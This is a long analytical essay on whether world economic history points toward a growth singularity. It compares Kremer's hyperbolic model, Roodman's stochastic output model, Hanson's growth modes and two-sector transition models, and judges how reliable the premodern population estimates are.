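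Garfinkel also compared an exponential curve with a strict hyperbola. The exponential fitted better over the period from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution. When he added the observation for 10,000 BCE, the two curves fitted about equally badly.

Christiano objected to regressing growth rates from one short period to the next because the method is so sensitive to noise. He preferred to compare growth over periods as far apart as possible. In Kremer's figures, for example, population grew by an average of 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. If it had also grown at that rate from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, it would have started at only about 116,000. Kremer's estimate for 10,000 BCE is 4 million, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period.

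Garfinkel replied that a difference between two averages could still be due to chance, and a regression tests for that. The comparison also depends on the population estimate for the year 1. If 255 million people were alive then, the same calculation gives 2.2 million in 10,000 BCE, close enough to 4 million that the difference means little.

### When a step looks like a trend

Fitting the whole record makes B look much larger and more certain than fitting the early data alone. Garfinkel illustrates why with a hypothetical world that has no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards.

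Consider a hypothetical series with one growth rate per century from the year 0 to 2000. Population starts at 1 and stays there for seventeen centuries of zero growth. It then grows by 2% a year for three centuries, which begin with populations of 1, 7 and 52. Fitting "growth rate = a × P^B" by ordinary least squares gives a B of 0.58, with a standard error of 0.16. B has to be positive for the curve to give low growth at a population of 1 and high growth at 52.

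By the usual standards, this is strong evidence of superexponential growth. With an exponent of 0.58 and current growth of 2%, the fitted curve reaches a singularity in 86 years. But the growth rate in this world changed only once and will not change again.

The same problem arises with real data. Birchenall finds that three constant growth rates fit the population series very well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years ago, and 0.7% since.

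Kremer reports that an exponential function of the calendar date, with the right time constant, can displace population as the predictor of growth. He also allows that a series of particular historical events might account for the data. He keeps his model because it is simple, is based on economic theory and fits a very long period, and he sees no reason to abandon it for something more complicated. That argument is much weaker if most of the fit comes from the last three centuries.

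After 1700, however, actual growth kept rising with population for more than two centuries, as the table shows, instead of jumping to a new level and staying there as in Garfinkel's example. Christiano put a lot of weight on this because growth clearly accelerated in the only period with data that Garfinkel considers reliable. Garfinkel answered that a transition from farming to industry, spreading unevenly across countries over several centuries, would also look gradual in world totals. If he is right, the modern record fits either view.

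### What the errors can reveal

Roodman thought this criticism of Kremer went too far. He objected that a singularity needs only B above zero, and suggested that "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?" would have been a better title if the target was B = 1. He also argued that Garfinkel had neglected the errors, the gaps between a model and the data.

The claim that population follows a certain curve plus an error term is testable only if it includes an assumption about how the errors behave. If the errors can be anything, every curve fits, even the skyline of Manhattan, to use Roodman's example. The usual assumption is that the errors are independent of each other and average zero.

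A wrong model will normally violate that assumption. If a curve levels off in 1950 but population keeps rising, every error after 1950 will be positive. Runs of errors in the same direction are therefore a sign that the curve has the wrong shape, even when the overall fit looks close. Roodman argued that, by this standard, Garfinkel's hypothesis that growth "tended" to be "roughly" proportional to output could not be tested, because it did not specify how far growth might stray from the trend.

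Kremer's was the only earlier work Roodman had found that stated its statistical model explicitly and checked it. One check addressed the risk that two series can appear related by accident because both rise over time. One warning sign of this is that the errors drift without returning to zero. Kremer's test rejected such drift at the 1% level, though narrowly, with a statistic of −4.25 against a threshold of −4.23. He also found that errors were larger for shorter periods, as expected, and that early dates did not increase them further.

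His tests for a change in the relationship found no break at 1800 in the full sample, but one could appear when he ended the sample in 1960, before population growth began to slow. He thought it plausible that people became more productive at research around 1800, or that a cluster of related inventions arrived together. Either explanation would be a modest version of the phase transition view.

The check most relevant to Roodman's argument is the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when successive errors are unrelated and lower when they tend to have the same sign. It is 1.10 for Kremer's main regression and 0.84 for the version that gives long periods more weight, so the errors were not independent. Kremer suggests that a break around 200 BCE may be responsible. Allowing for breaks at 200 BCE and 1970 raises the statistic to 1.73.

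The statistic for the step example is 1.13. Roodman is therefore right that the errors carry information Garfinkel's example ignored, because they show that a smooth curve is the wrong shape for a world with one jump. But Kremer's main regression has almost the same value, so his errors can't rule out a jump. The recent slowdown in population growth, among other things, could also produce such a low value. Even so, the checks are less reassuring than Roodman's praise might suggest.

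Garfinkel conceded most of the methodological criticism. He said that his complaint about Kremer's regressions was about the estimated coefficients, not the checks on the errors, and agreed that he had never stated what would count as confirming the hypothesis. He then proposed as a standard that, with perfectly accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a plausible model of the noise, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5. His own interval of −0.2 to 0.5 suggests that the hypothesis would be close to failing, though it does not quite apply that standard, because he used data starting 5,000 years earlier and assumed normally distributed errors.

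Many of the early figures seemed to him close to "armchair guesses", and he said the regressions did not substantially affect his views in either direction.

Garfinkel and Roodman disagreed partly because they had different aims. Garfinkel mainly wanted to know whether Kremer's theory explains the Industrial Revolution, and nearly all the data that matter for that question predate it. Roodman was more interested in extrapolating the trend, and Garfinkel accepted that leaving out the modern data would waste the best information for doing so.

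Roodman also found a flaw in Kremer's treatment of the errors. Kremer adds a separate random error to each period's growth rate, but a plague in one decade leaves fewer people in the next, which in Kremer's theory means fewer ideas and slower growth. A shock should therefore affect all later growth, and the effects of shocks should build up over a century. Roodman built a model that accounts for this.

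## Roodman's model of world output with random shocks

Roodman applied this model, in which every shock carries forward, to world output instead of population because he thinks output better reflects a society's capacity to innovate. He makes probably the most careful statistical case for long-run acceleration, and he also reports the model's failures, which are mostly in the two centuries with the best data.

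Roodman released the paper in June 2020, together with his essay, and posted a version to the research archive arXiv in May 2026. The main results are the same and the data still end in 2019, but he rewrote the introduction. He opened the 2020 version with broad questions, such as whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were one-offs, while in the 2026 version he tests the expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up.

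### The series

The main series has 36 estimates of gross world product, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first two estimates are 5,000 years apart, and the last two are nine years apart.

Each figure is population multiplied by income per person. Up to 1400, the population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer also used. The income figures come mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated world income for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 but not for the years between. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. He acknowledges that this makes income per person fall slightly between 1300 and 1400 in his series, although historians think the Black Death raised European incomes.

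Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population in the series grows about 110-fold, while income per person grows by little more than half. The premodern part of the series therefore mostly repeats Kremer's population data. A better statistical method may extract more information from those data, but it adds no new evidence about ancient growth.

### How a shock carries forward

A stochastic differential equation is a rule for how something changes from one instant to the next, with a predictable part and a random part. Roodman's is

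dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Here Y is output in billions of dollars and dt is a very short stretch of time. The random part, dW, is as likely to be positive as negative, and its variance equals the length of that stretch. Dividing by Y gives a more familiar form:

growth over a short time = (s × Y^B + δ) × time + a random shock

The constant s plays the same role as a in the basic growth equation. The constant δ is a steady gain or loss that doesn't depend on the economy's size, such as the loss from tools wearing out, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

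With B at 0.55, a plague that halves output also slows later growth by about a third until the economy recovers its former size. A lucky early invention has the opposite effect, and the gains compound.

The equation also removes an inconsistency in Kremer's method. Suppose growth over any five years equals a × Y^B plus a random error. The error in the first five years changes output, which changes growth in the next five, so the correct ten-year equation is more complicated than the five-year one. Kremer's regression uses the same simple form for periods of every length, which can't be correct for all of them. Roodman's equation avoids this problem by describing growth at each instant. Adding up the instants gives a probability distribution for output after nine years or 5,000, and each observation is then weighted by how much information it provides.

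Roodman checked the method on simulated histories in which he knew the true B. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for a regression like Kremer's. But he generated those histories with his own model, so the comparison measures how much precision the method gains if the model is right and doesn't test whether it is right.

### What the fitted model implies

The fit gives a B of 0.55 and a δ indistinguishable from zero. A version of the model that allows only exponential growth fits far worse, and a statistical test decisively rejects it.

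Roodman then ran the fitted model 10,000 times from the starting point in 10,000 BCE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulated histories. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because he had fitted the model to the same output series, which pulls the middle of the simulations toward actual output.

The simulated histories also vary widely. The median year in which output reaches infinity is 1527, but in a plot of only twenty runs, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE. By his formulas, random shocks alone spread the middle 90% of explosion dates from roughly 1900 BCE to 7400 CE. Early growth was so slow that shocks mattered as much as the trend. At the output level of 10,000 BCE, the fitted equation gives trend growth of about 15% per thousand years, while shocks over the same period typically add or remove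 about 16%.

When the model starts from 2019, the median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range describes how precisely the data determine the median. The explosion date itself would vary even if every parameter were known exactly, with output exploding before 2040 in about one run in twenty and after 2059 in about one in twenty.

In Roodman's model, the chance that world output never explodes, starting from 2019, is about 1 in 10^69. He had hoped that including randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. The figure assumes that the model has the right form, and the chance that it doesn't is vastly larger than 1 in 10^69.

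The dates also depend on which data he includes:

| Data | B | Median explosion year, starting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman "mildly" prefers the last row because yearly figures contain booms and slumps that soon reverse, and he suspects these reversals bias the estimate of B downward. That's a sensible reason, but switching to yearly data moves the date by 26 years, more than the 16-year margin around 2047.

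Roodman starts in 10,000 BCE because he doubts that the time before language can be modelled well. When he fits the model to a series covering a million years, it implies a 98% chance that early humans' growth would never take off. He suggests that humanity may have been very lucky, and that only the lucky histories contain anyone to write about them, or that the model leaves out something important. He thinks the second explanation is certainly true.

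Errors in the early data have less effect than one might expect. When Roodman divided the oldest output figures by 2.7, with smaller adjustments for later dates, B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. Multiplying instead gave 0.62 and 2043. But both tests move all the early estimates in the same direction, so they do little to address errors that change the shape of the path, such as estimates that are too high for the year 1 and too low for 1000.

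The model does worse with other series. For population, it gives almost the same B, 0.56, but a median explosion date of 2175, presumably because birth rates have fallen. For world income per person, B rises to 1.70, and the median simulated history starts in 10,000 BCE and explodes around 6800 BCE. An equation with one variable has trouble producing thousands of years of flat income followed by a sudden rise.

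### Where the predictions go wrong

In the most revealing test, Roodman took each date in the series from 1600 onward, fitted the model only to earlier observations, and simulated output up to that date. He then calculated the percentile at which actual output fell among the simulations. If the model is right, these percentiles should be scattered evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next.

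Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from 1700. Average growth in Roodman's series rose from 0.13% a year in the 17th century to 0.52% from 1700 to 1820. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fitted data then included the earlier surge. The four observations since 1990 are all at low percentiles. The equation fitted to the whole series gives growth of about 7% a year at 2019's level of output, roughly twice the actual rate in the 2010s.

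If the errors were independent, three results in a row above the 90th percentile would occur somewhere among his fourteen dates only about 1% of the time. In a formal test on the model fitted to the whole series, successive errors also resembled each other more than would be expected by chance (p = 0.007).

By the standard Roodman applied in his exchange with Garfinkel, runs of errors like these mean the curve has the wrong shape. Growth rose more abruptly in the 19th century than his equation allows, and has levelled off more since. A single large transition would produce this pattern, and he writes that the results strongly suggest that 19th-century growth "broke with the past". Long-lasting influences on an accelerating trend, such as wars or the spread of schooling, could also produce such runs, so the test doesn't settle which explanation is right. The model also can't easily show whether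 growth was accelerating before 1500, because the fitting procedure often failed with so few observations.

The runs also make his estimates of uncertainty less reliable. The model assumes that the shocks in each doubling of output are unrelated to those in the last, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. If slow decades tend to follow slow decades, they cancel much less. With a correlation of 0.5 between each shock and the next, the total effect of many shocks varies about 1.7 times as much as it would if they were independent. Correlated errors also mean that the 36 observations contain less information than 36 independent ones would, so the standard error of 0.05 on B and the 16 years around 2047 are probably too small.

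The model allows too little persistence over decades, but it also allows far too much variation from year to year. Roodman chose the form of the random term so that he could solve the equation exactly, and he warns that this may misstate how random economic history has been. For an economy of the size reached in 2019, his estimates imply that a typical shock in a single year is about 10% of output. In his yearly series since 1950, output never fell by as much as 1% or grew by as much as 8%. It is unclear which error matters more for a forecast of the next thirty years, but persistence becomes more important the further ahead one looks.

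### Several inputs that feed each other

Roodman also studied models that represent how output is produced, which a single equation for output leaves out. In these models, an economy combines labour, capital, skills and technology, and reinvests part of its output in each of these inputs. The models contain no random shocks.

His essay illustrates the mechanism with small numbers. Each input starts at 1, and so does output. Over one generation, people reinvest enough to add 1 unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. With four times as much to reinvest, people add 4 units to each input, bringing it to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. After another generation, each input is 42 and output is 1,764. Output has multiplied by 4, then 9, then 49. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled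 each generation.

In a more realistic simulation, Roodman added wear, death and forgetting, and started with plenty of people but little of anything else. Population fell at first. The economy then barely changed for centuries before exploding around 1800, a date he chose the starting values to produce. When he started technology, capital and skills about 0.3% lower, the economy never took off and slowly declined.

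This shows that a long stagnation can be followed by a sudden take-off without any change in the underlying process. But the stagnation lasts so long only because the economy starts almost exactly at the threshold between growth and decay. If it had started much further above that threshold, output would have exploded sooner.

These models almost never produce constant growth once every input depends on output. If output is slightly above the level at which it would stay constant, reinvestment exceeds losses and growth builds on itself. If output is slightly below that level, the reverse happens.

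In the simulation, this instability would disappear only if ideas got harder to find very quickly, with each doubling of technology cutting the technology gained from a given amount of research spending to 1/512 of its previous level or less. The US estimate by Bloom and colleagues, which Roodman recalculated to suit his model, implies a cut to about one-eighth.

That wide margin depends on giving natural resources, which he holds fixed, a weight of only 10% in production. With a weight of one-third, which land has in Kremer's farming economy, the same formula puts the limit at one-quarter instead of 1/512. The US estimate would then no longer guarantee instability. His result is more convincing for an industrial economy than for the millennia before 1700, the period in dispute.

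He also uses the formula in reverse to estimate how quickly ideas must have become harder to find for B to equal 0.55. He finds that they hardly did, since research spending brought roughly constant gains in technology over the long run. He concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in the last fifty years without any clear trend over the longer history. He reaches this conclusion by assuming that one accelerating process links the two periods, so it can't also be evidence for such a process.

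### When explosion turns into collapse

Fixed resources slow growth in the simulation but don't stop it. In another version, Roodman made production deplete natural resources but also let them grow by 0.1% a year, since sunlight keeps replenishing the biosphere. This growth in resources brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years. But as output surges, production uses up resources faster than they recover, and their collapse reduces output to zero.

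He uses this to show that a model with accelerating growth need not end in infinite output, and argues that it's therefore a mistake to dismiss all such models because the simplest ones contain infinities. He doesn't offer the model as a forecast. It fixes how much damage each unit of output does and how much people invest, so nobody in it can switch fuels, clean up rivers or slow down when resources run short.

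Roodman takes the model's predictions of infinite output as a sign of instability, because an economy whose growth rate depends on its size tends to move away from any steady path. He calls these predictions "stimulants to our imaginations" and thinks the range of plausible futures is much wider than the usual projections suggest.

The obvious evidence against this is the steady growth of rich countries. US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman replies that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. Charles Jones has proposed population growth as the most plausible source of constant growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, without a matching fall in the growth of output per person. Roodman therefore thinks it hard to rule out that the steady growth is temporary. That is a fair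 point about the theory, but two centuries of steady growth are still evidence, and they come from the best-measured part of the record.

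## Models in which growth rises in steps

The errors in Roodman's smooth curve are what one would expect if growth had jumped once and then levelled off. Robin Hanson built a model with such jumps two decades before Roodman's.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) applies the idea of growth modes to two million years of world output. He revised the paper several times, and the figures here come from the May 2000 version. In his essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Roodman credits Hanson as the first to study output rather than population over such a long span.

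Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, most of them from DeLong, who inferred early incomes from the rate of population growth. For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. He estimated the growth rate of the forager economy from only three data points, these two and the usual figure of 4 million people for 10,000 BCE.

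His simplest version adds up exponential curves. Farming starts as a tiny part of the world economy but grows faster than foraging, so it barely affects the total for a long time and then dominates it. Four curves fit well, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson found the 58-year curve hard to interpret, since it seemed to be there only to make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough. He therefore preferred a formula that lets each transition be sharp or gradual:

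output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode and y the new one. When a = 1, the formula is simple addition. Higher values make the switch sharper, and values near zero stretch it out. With this formula Hanson needs only three curves:

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times |
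| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The "previous mode" for foraging is the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to the fact that farming competed with foraging for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

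The fit's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But its industrial mode is largely a projection, because the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. In Hanson's formula, the growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. For 2020, when the modes contribute equally, the formula predicts growth of about 5.5% a year, rising toward 11%. Actual growth was about 3%. Part of the gap may be due to Hanson's data, which had growth near 5% around 2000, faster than most estimates, but growth has not risen since.

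Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data ending in 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the 20th century, and in his series it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the transition to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly differed from the estimate from the full data. He concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

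### Extrapolating from two transitions

To predict the next mode, Hanson assumed that each speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution. Dividing the current mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision of Hanson's forecast is misleading. One of the three speed-ups compares the human population with animal brains, so only two are transitions in the human economy. The second of those depends on a growth rate nobody has observed. Even if Hanson's assumption is right, a fourth speed-up has only a 50% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the first three.

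The forecast also depends on which version of the model Hanson uses. The four-curve version fits almost as well, but its forecast for the next doubling time ranges from about three weeks to four years. Hanson first announced the idea in June 1998 in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to an online mailing list, where he gave a range of one month to four years.

The date of the next mode is even harder to predict. If the industrial mode had raised output by as much as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using brain growth as a guide gives 2072, and a different way of measuring how long each mode lasted gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In the May 2000 version, Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. By December he was more cautious, writing in the abstract of Hanson (2000) that the pattern only "weakly"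 suggests a new mode in which output doubles in days.

### S-curves and ceilings

Garfinkel calls Hanson's model the neatest alternative to hyperbolic growth, but he doubts that premodern growth looked like clean exponentials. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he describes two other possibilities.

One such model is a series of three S-curves. Growth surges after a breakthrough such as farming, then slows as people use up the opportunities it created, until another breakthrough comes. The economic historian Anton Howes made a similar point about single inventions. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain the most, later ones gain less, and the gains stop once every farm has a tractor. Total growth looks exponential when many such improvements come close together, and the economy seems to stagnate when they are far apart.

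If the modern era is also an S-curve, growth should slow toward zero as people run out of major inventions, unless something starts a new curve. Hanson's industrial mode, by contrast, would continue at its full growth rate until a faster mode replaced it.

Garfinkel leans toward the other possibility, that growth rates varied irregularly below a rough ceiling that rose from one era to the next. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much property, whereas farmers could clear land, breed better crops and acquire draft animals. Farming economies could therefore grow faster, though still slowly by modern standards.

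Kremer's population figures fit the description "irregular growth below a ceiling" fairly well. Between 5000 BCE and 1700, the growth rate neither rises steadily, as in a hyperbola, nor falls steadily, as in an S-curve. But many other sets of numbers would also have fit this description, so the agreement is weak evidence.

### How a model can produce a transition

Hanson's curves describe jumps in growth without explaining them. Roodman objected that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution already existed two million years ago and took time to become measurable. He had seen no simple theory in which the current state of the economy determines when the next jump happens.

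Some economic theories produce a single jump in growth. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) describes an economy with two ways of making the same product. Family farms use land, labour and a little capital. Factories use only labour and capital, so they can multiply without running short of land. At first, factory methods are too unproductive for anyone to use, but they improve at a constant rate until opening a factory becomes profitable.

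Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2025), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, simplify this model by leaving out capital, which makes it easy to work through. With a land share of s,

farm output = (farm technology × farm workers)^(1−s)

factory output = factory technology × factory workers

Let s be one-third, and suppose everyone farms and produces 1 unit, just enough to live on. Population grows by 0.1% a year, and farm technology improves just fast enough to keep income at 1. Because land is scarce, an extra farmer adds only two-thirds of a unit.

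Suppose a factory worker can produce only 0.01 units at first, but this output grows by 2% a year. For 210 years, factories are not worth running, and the improvement has no effect on the economy. Then a factory worker can produce two-thirds of a unit, as much as an extra farmer adds, and people start to leave the land.

They keep leaving until an extra farmer again adds as much as a factory worker produces. With a land share of one-third, the share of people farming has to fall by about 6% a year to keep up with the 2% improvement in factories. Income per person equals factory technology × (1 + half the share of people still farming), which gives the following path:

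| Years after the first factory | Share of people farming | Growth of income per person | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.1% a year |
| 12 | 49% | 0.8% a year | 0.9% a year |
| 38 | 10% | 1.7% a year | 1.8% a year |
| 77 | 1% | 2.0% a year | 2.1% a year |

Technology improves at the same constant rates before and after the switch, yet growth in total output rises about twentyfold. The rise is gradual, so someone who saw only these 77 years would find growth increasing with the size of the economy and might extrapolate it to a singularity, although growth will never exceed 2.1%.

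Hansen and Prescott's fuller model behaves similarly. Farms' share of the economy's labour and capital takes three 35-year generations to fall below 1%. They show that the transition is inevitable as long as factory technology keeps improving, because wages and the cost of capital stay constant in a Malthusian economy, so factories only need to reach a fixed level of productivity. Their model does not explain why birth rates later fell, or why England industrialised before China, though they suggest that institutions and policies may have made the difference.

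The weakness of this explanation is that it assumes factory technology improves on its own. Hansen and Prescott chose an improvement rate of about 1.2% a year to match growth after the Second World War, and they apply it to the centuries before factories existed. It's hard to see what could have improved factory methods that fast when nobody was using them. Modelers can also choose the technology's starting level freely. In the example above, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 delays the transition by 115 years. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2026) note in *Agricultural Employment and the Economic Transition from Malthus to Solow* that economists usually set up these models so that the transition happens at the date they already have in mind.

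Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke avoid this by estimating the date from farm employment. In their model, the share of people farming falls at a constant rate once the transition starts, so they measure that rate in recent decades and project it back to the year when everyone farmed. This puts the start of the transition at 1812 in the United Kingdom, 1875 in the United States and 1965 in India. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke did not use output to find these dates, but British and American growth in output per person was higher after them and kept rising, as the model predicts.

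This is better evidence than a model fitted to a known date, but it concerns only the transition. A British start in 1812 also comes too late to explain the surge in world output between 1700 and 1820 in Roodman's series.

### Models that combine both views

In Oded Galor's unified growth theory, growth accelerates slowly before it jumps, because the growth rate of technology depends on the population's size and education. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) summarises the theory in a few equations. In the Malthusian era, the process works much like Kremer's feedback loop. Parents care about both how many children they have and what those children will earn. Once technology changes quickly enough, education raises children's future earnings so much that parents have fewer children and educate them more. Technology then improves even faster, and population growth no longer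 absorbs the gains.

Charles Jones's model of the Industrial Revolution also includes Kremer's feedback from people to ideas, but adds institutions that reward innovation, such as property rights. In his simulations, the most important factor in the transition to modern growth is arguably a rise in the share of output that goes to inventors, so population growth alone does not account for the timing. The model reproduces the history of population well, but Jones took his population figures from Kremer, so the match isn't independent support for either model.

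These theories partly answer Roodman's objection, because in both of them earlier developments can lead to a transition. They also make the distinction between continuous acceleration and a step less sharp, since growth could have been rising slightly for thousands of years and still have changed in kind around 1800. But each theory explains one transition that economists already knew about, and neither gives a general rule for when jumps happen.

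### The dispute over simplicity

Christiano thought Garfinkel was too favorable to step models even before considering how well they fit. Hanson's preferred version has eight adjustable numbers: a starting level and a growth rate for each of the three modes, plus two values of *a*. Roodman's equation has four. A model with twice as many parameters should fit better even if it is wrong. Each extra parameter also spreads the model's prior probability over more possible histories, leaving less for the one that fits.

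Christiano argued that people take three exponentials seriously only because of a folk belief that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden. He thought that if Garfinkel distrusts early population figures because they are guesses, Garfinkel should be equally wary of this belief. Christiano also pressed his point that growth rose gradually after 1500, which clean exponentials fit badly.

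Hanson's model has five or six more parameters than a simple hyperbola, but a large enough improvement in fit can justify them. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for weighing fit against complexity, subtracts about 2 points for each extra parameter when there are 54 observations, so the penalty would be 10 to 12 points. Cutting the average error from 10% to 1.7% would add about 96 points.

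That calculation wrongly assumes that the errors are independent. Hanson says that most of what his model misses is fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so one error tends to resemble the next. He also compared his model with a hyperbola in which shocks do not carry forward, which is much easier to beat than Roodman's model. A fair comparison would give both models the same kind of random shocks. Christiano predicted, but did not show, that Roodman's model would do better in such a test on China's population, despite having fewer parameters.

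The two-technology model supports Garfinkel's reply that a real transition need not look like a clean jump. Growth rises gradually within each country, and if countries start as far apart as 1812 and 1965, the world total will rise more gradually still. He added that the early modern data are also poor, and that crops from the Americas, especially potatoes and corn, may have caused a one-off surge in population after 1500. (As late as the 1970s, he recalled, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.)

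He conceded that historians' accounts rest on imperfect evidence and often disagree. But he thought the many qualitative differences he listed between farming and industrial societies should count at least as much as a preference for simple equations.

Garfinkel had named seven differences, including energy sources, transport, education and organised research. Christiano objected that if seven separate factors affect growth and each changes at its own time, total growth should rise smoothly. A sudden jump would require a reason for them all to change together. Garfinkel answered that they did change within a few centuries, whatever the reason, and that historians often describe one change as setting off others. He admitted that these accounts never fully satisfied him.

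Christiano was more open to a jump at the start of farming. If total food is what people grow plus what they find, growth can rise sharply once the amount they grow becomes large. He guessed that any later jump would happen in a similar way, when a small, fast-growing part of the world economy comes to dominate the total. This is Hanson's mechanism, so they disagreed more about whether growth had jumped around 1800 than about how it could jump.

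### Counting by years or by doublings

If accelerations happen at random, they might have the same chance of happening each year, or the same chance each time output doubles. Christiano favours the second assumption, so he expects the next acceleration to come sooner if the economy is already growing faster.

The choice affects how much weight each period gets. About 96% of the time since 10,000 BCE came before 1500, but in Roodman's series, output doubled seven or eight times before 1500 and about eight times after it. Counting by doublings therefore gives the last five centuries, which clearly contain an acceleration, slightly more weight than the previous 11,500 years.

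Counting in doublings of the economy rather than in years also changes the forecast. Suppose the Industrial Revolution was the only acceleration since 10,000 BCE. One acceleration in 12,000 years implies a chance of less than 1% per century. One in fifteen or sixteen doublings implies a chance of roughly one in four over the next century, because an economy growing at 3% a year doubles about four times in that period. A single past event is too little evidence for confidence in either estimate, but the difference between them comes entirely from the unit of counting.

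Counting by doublings can also weaken the case for acceleration. Fifty years of steady 3% growth is a tiny fraction of 12,000 years, but it contains more than two doublings. Steady growth over those fifty years is therefore much stronger evidence against acceleration when one counts by doublings rather than by years. Christiano accepted that decades of slowing growth should raise the probability of stagnation.

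Hanson gives two reasons why doublings could be the right unit. A faster way of growing may be possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or people in a larger economy may make more attempts to find one. In both cases the size of the economy matters, as it does in Kremer's theory, but here it affects only the timing of jumps. If the Industrial Revolution depended instead on events peculiar to Britain, there is less reason to count by doublings.

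### Whether growth could jump again

A step model can also imply a singularity. In Hanson's table, growth speeds up by a factor of 140 to 250 each time output has risen by a factor of a few hundred. This corresponds to an average growth exponent of about 0.9, although the growth rate is constant between jumps. If the pattern continued, a mode in which output doubled every two weeks might last eight doublings, or about four months. In the next mode, output would double roughly every two hours, and the mode would last less than a day. Roodman pointed out that the durations shrink so quickly that infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time. But Hanson expected the economy to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

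*A note on historical economic growth*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, also raises the possibility, without relying on Hanson's numbers, that if modern growth came from a new mode, there might be another, faster one. Roodman finds episodic growth plausible and gives significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more episodes. Garfinkel thinks that someone fully convinced by the step model should consider how likely another jump is, given that growth has already jumped twice. He thinks this probability would be lower than the one from extrapolating a hyperbola, but still not low.

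## How reliable the premodern estimates are

The curves and growth modes described above rest on a few tables, most of which borrow from one another. Nearly all the population figures for the years before about 1500 go back to the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. The output figures are population multiplied by income per person, and economists mostly assumed the income figures or inferred them from population.

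### Where the population figures come from

For populations before 10,000 BCE, Kremer relied on E. S. Deevey's 1960 *Scientific American* article. Deevey multiplied the inhabited area by a guess at population density. For 300,000 BCE, he assumed 85 million square kilometres and 0.012 people per square kilometre, which gives about a million people.

Hanson (2000) dismissed Deevey's figures as "forty year old speculations" and substituted two newer ones, but Roodman doubts that these are any better. One is a genetic estimate of the breeding population from which modern people descend, which may have been much smaller than the number of people alive. The other puts the population at half a million between one million and 500,000 BCE. But its stated density and area multiply to 9.7 million, more than the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE. When Roodman wrote to Kenneth Weiss, who had published the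 figure, Weiss quickly assumed that he had made a mistake. Two of the three data points behind Hanson's growth rate for foragers are therefore very doubtful.

Kremer took his population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from McEvedy and Jones. He says their figures after 200 BCE are sums of regional estimates, based mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. He says the earlier figures are based on archaeology and anthropology, but this is hard to reconcile with *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, in which Garfinkel could trace the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE only to one speculative paragraph. Seven of Kremer's estimates fall in that period, and they are his only evidence on whether growth sped up during the first 9,600 years of farming.

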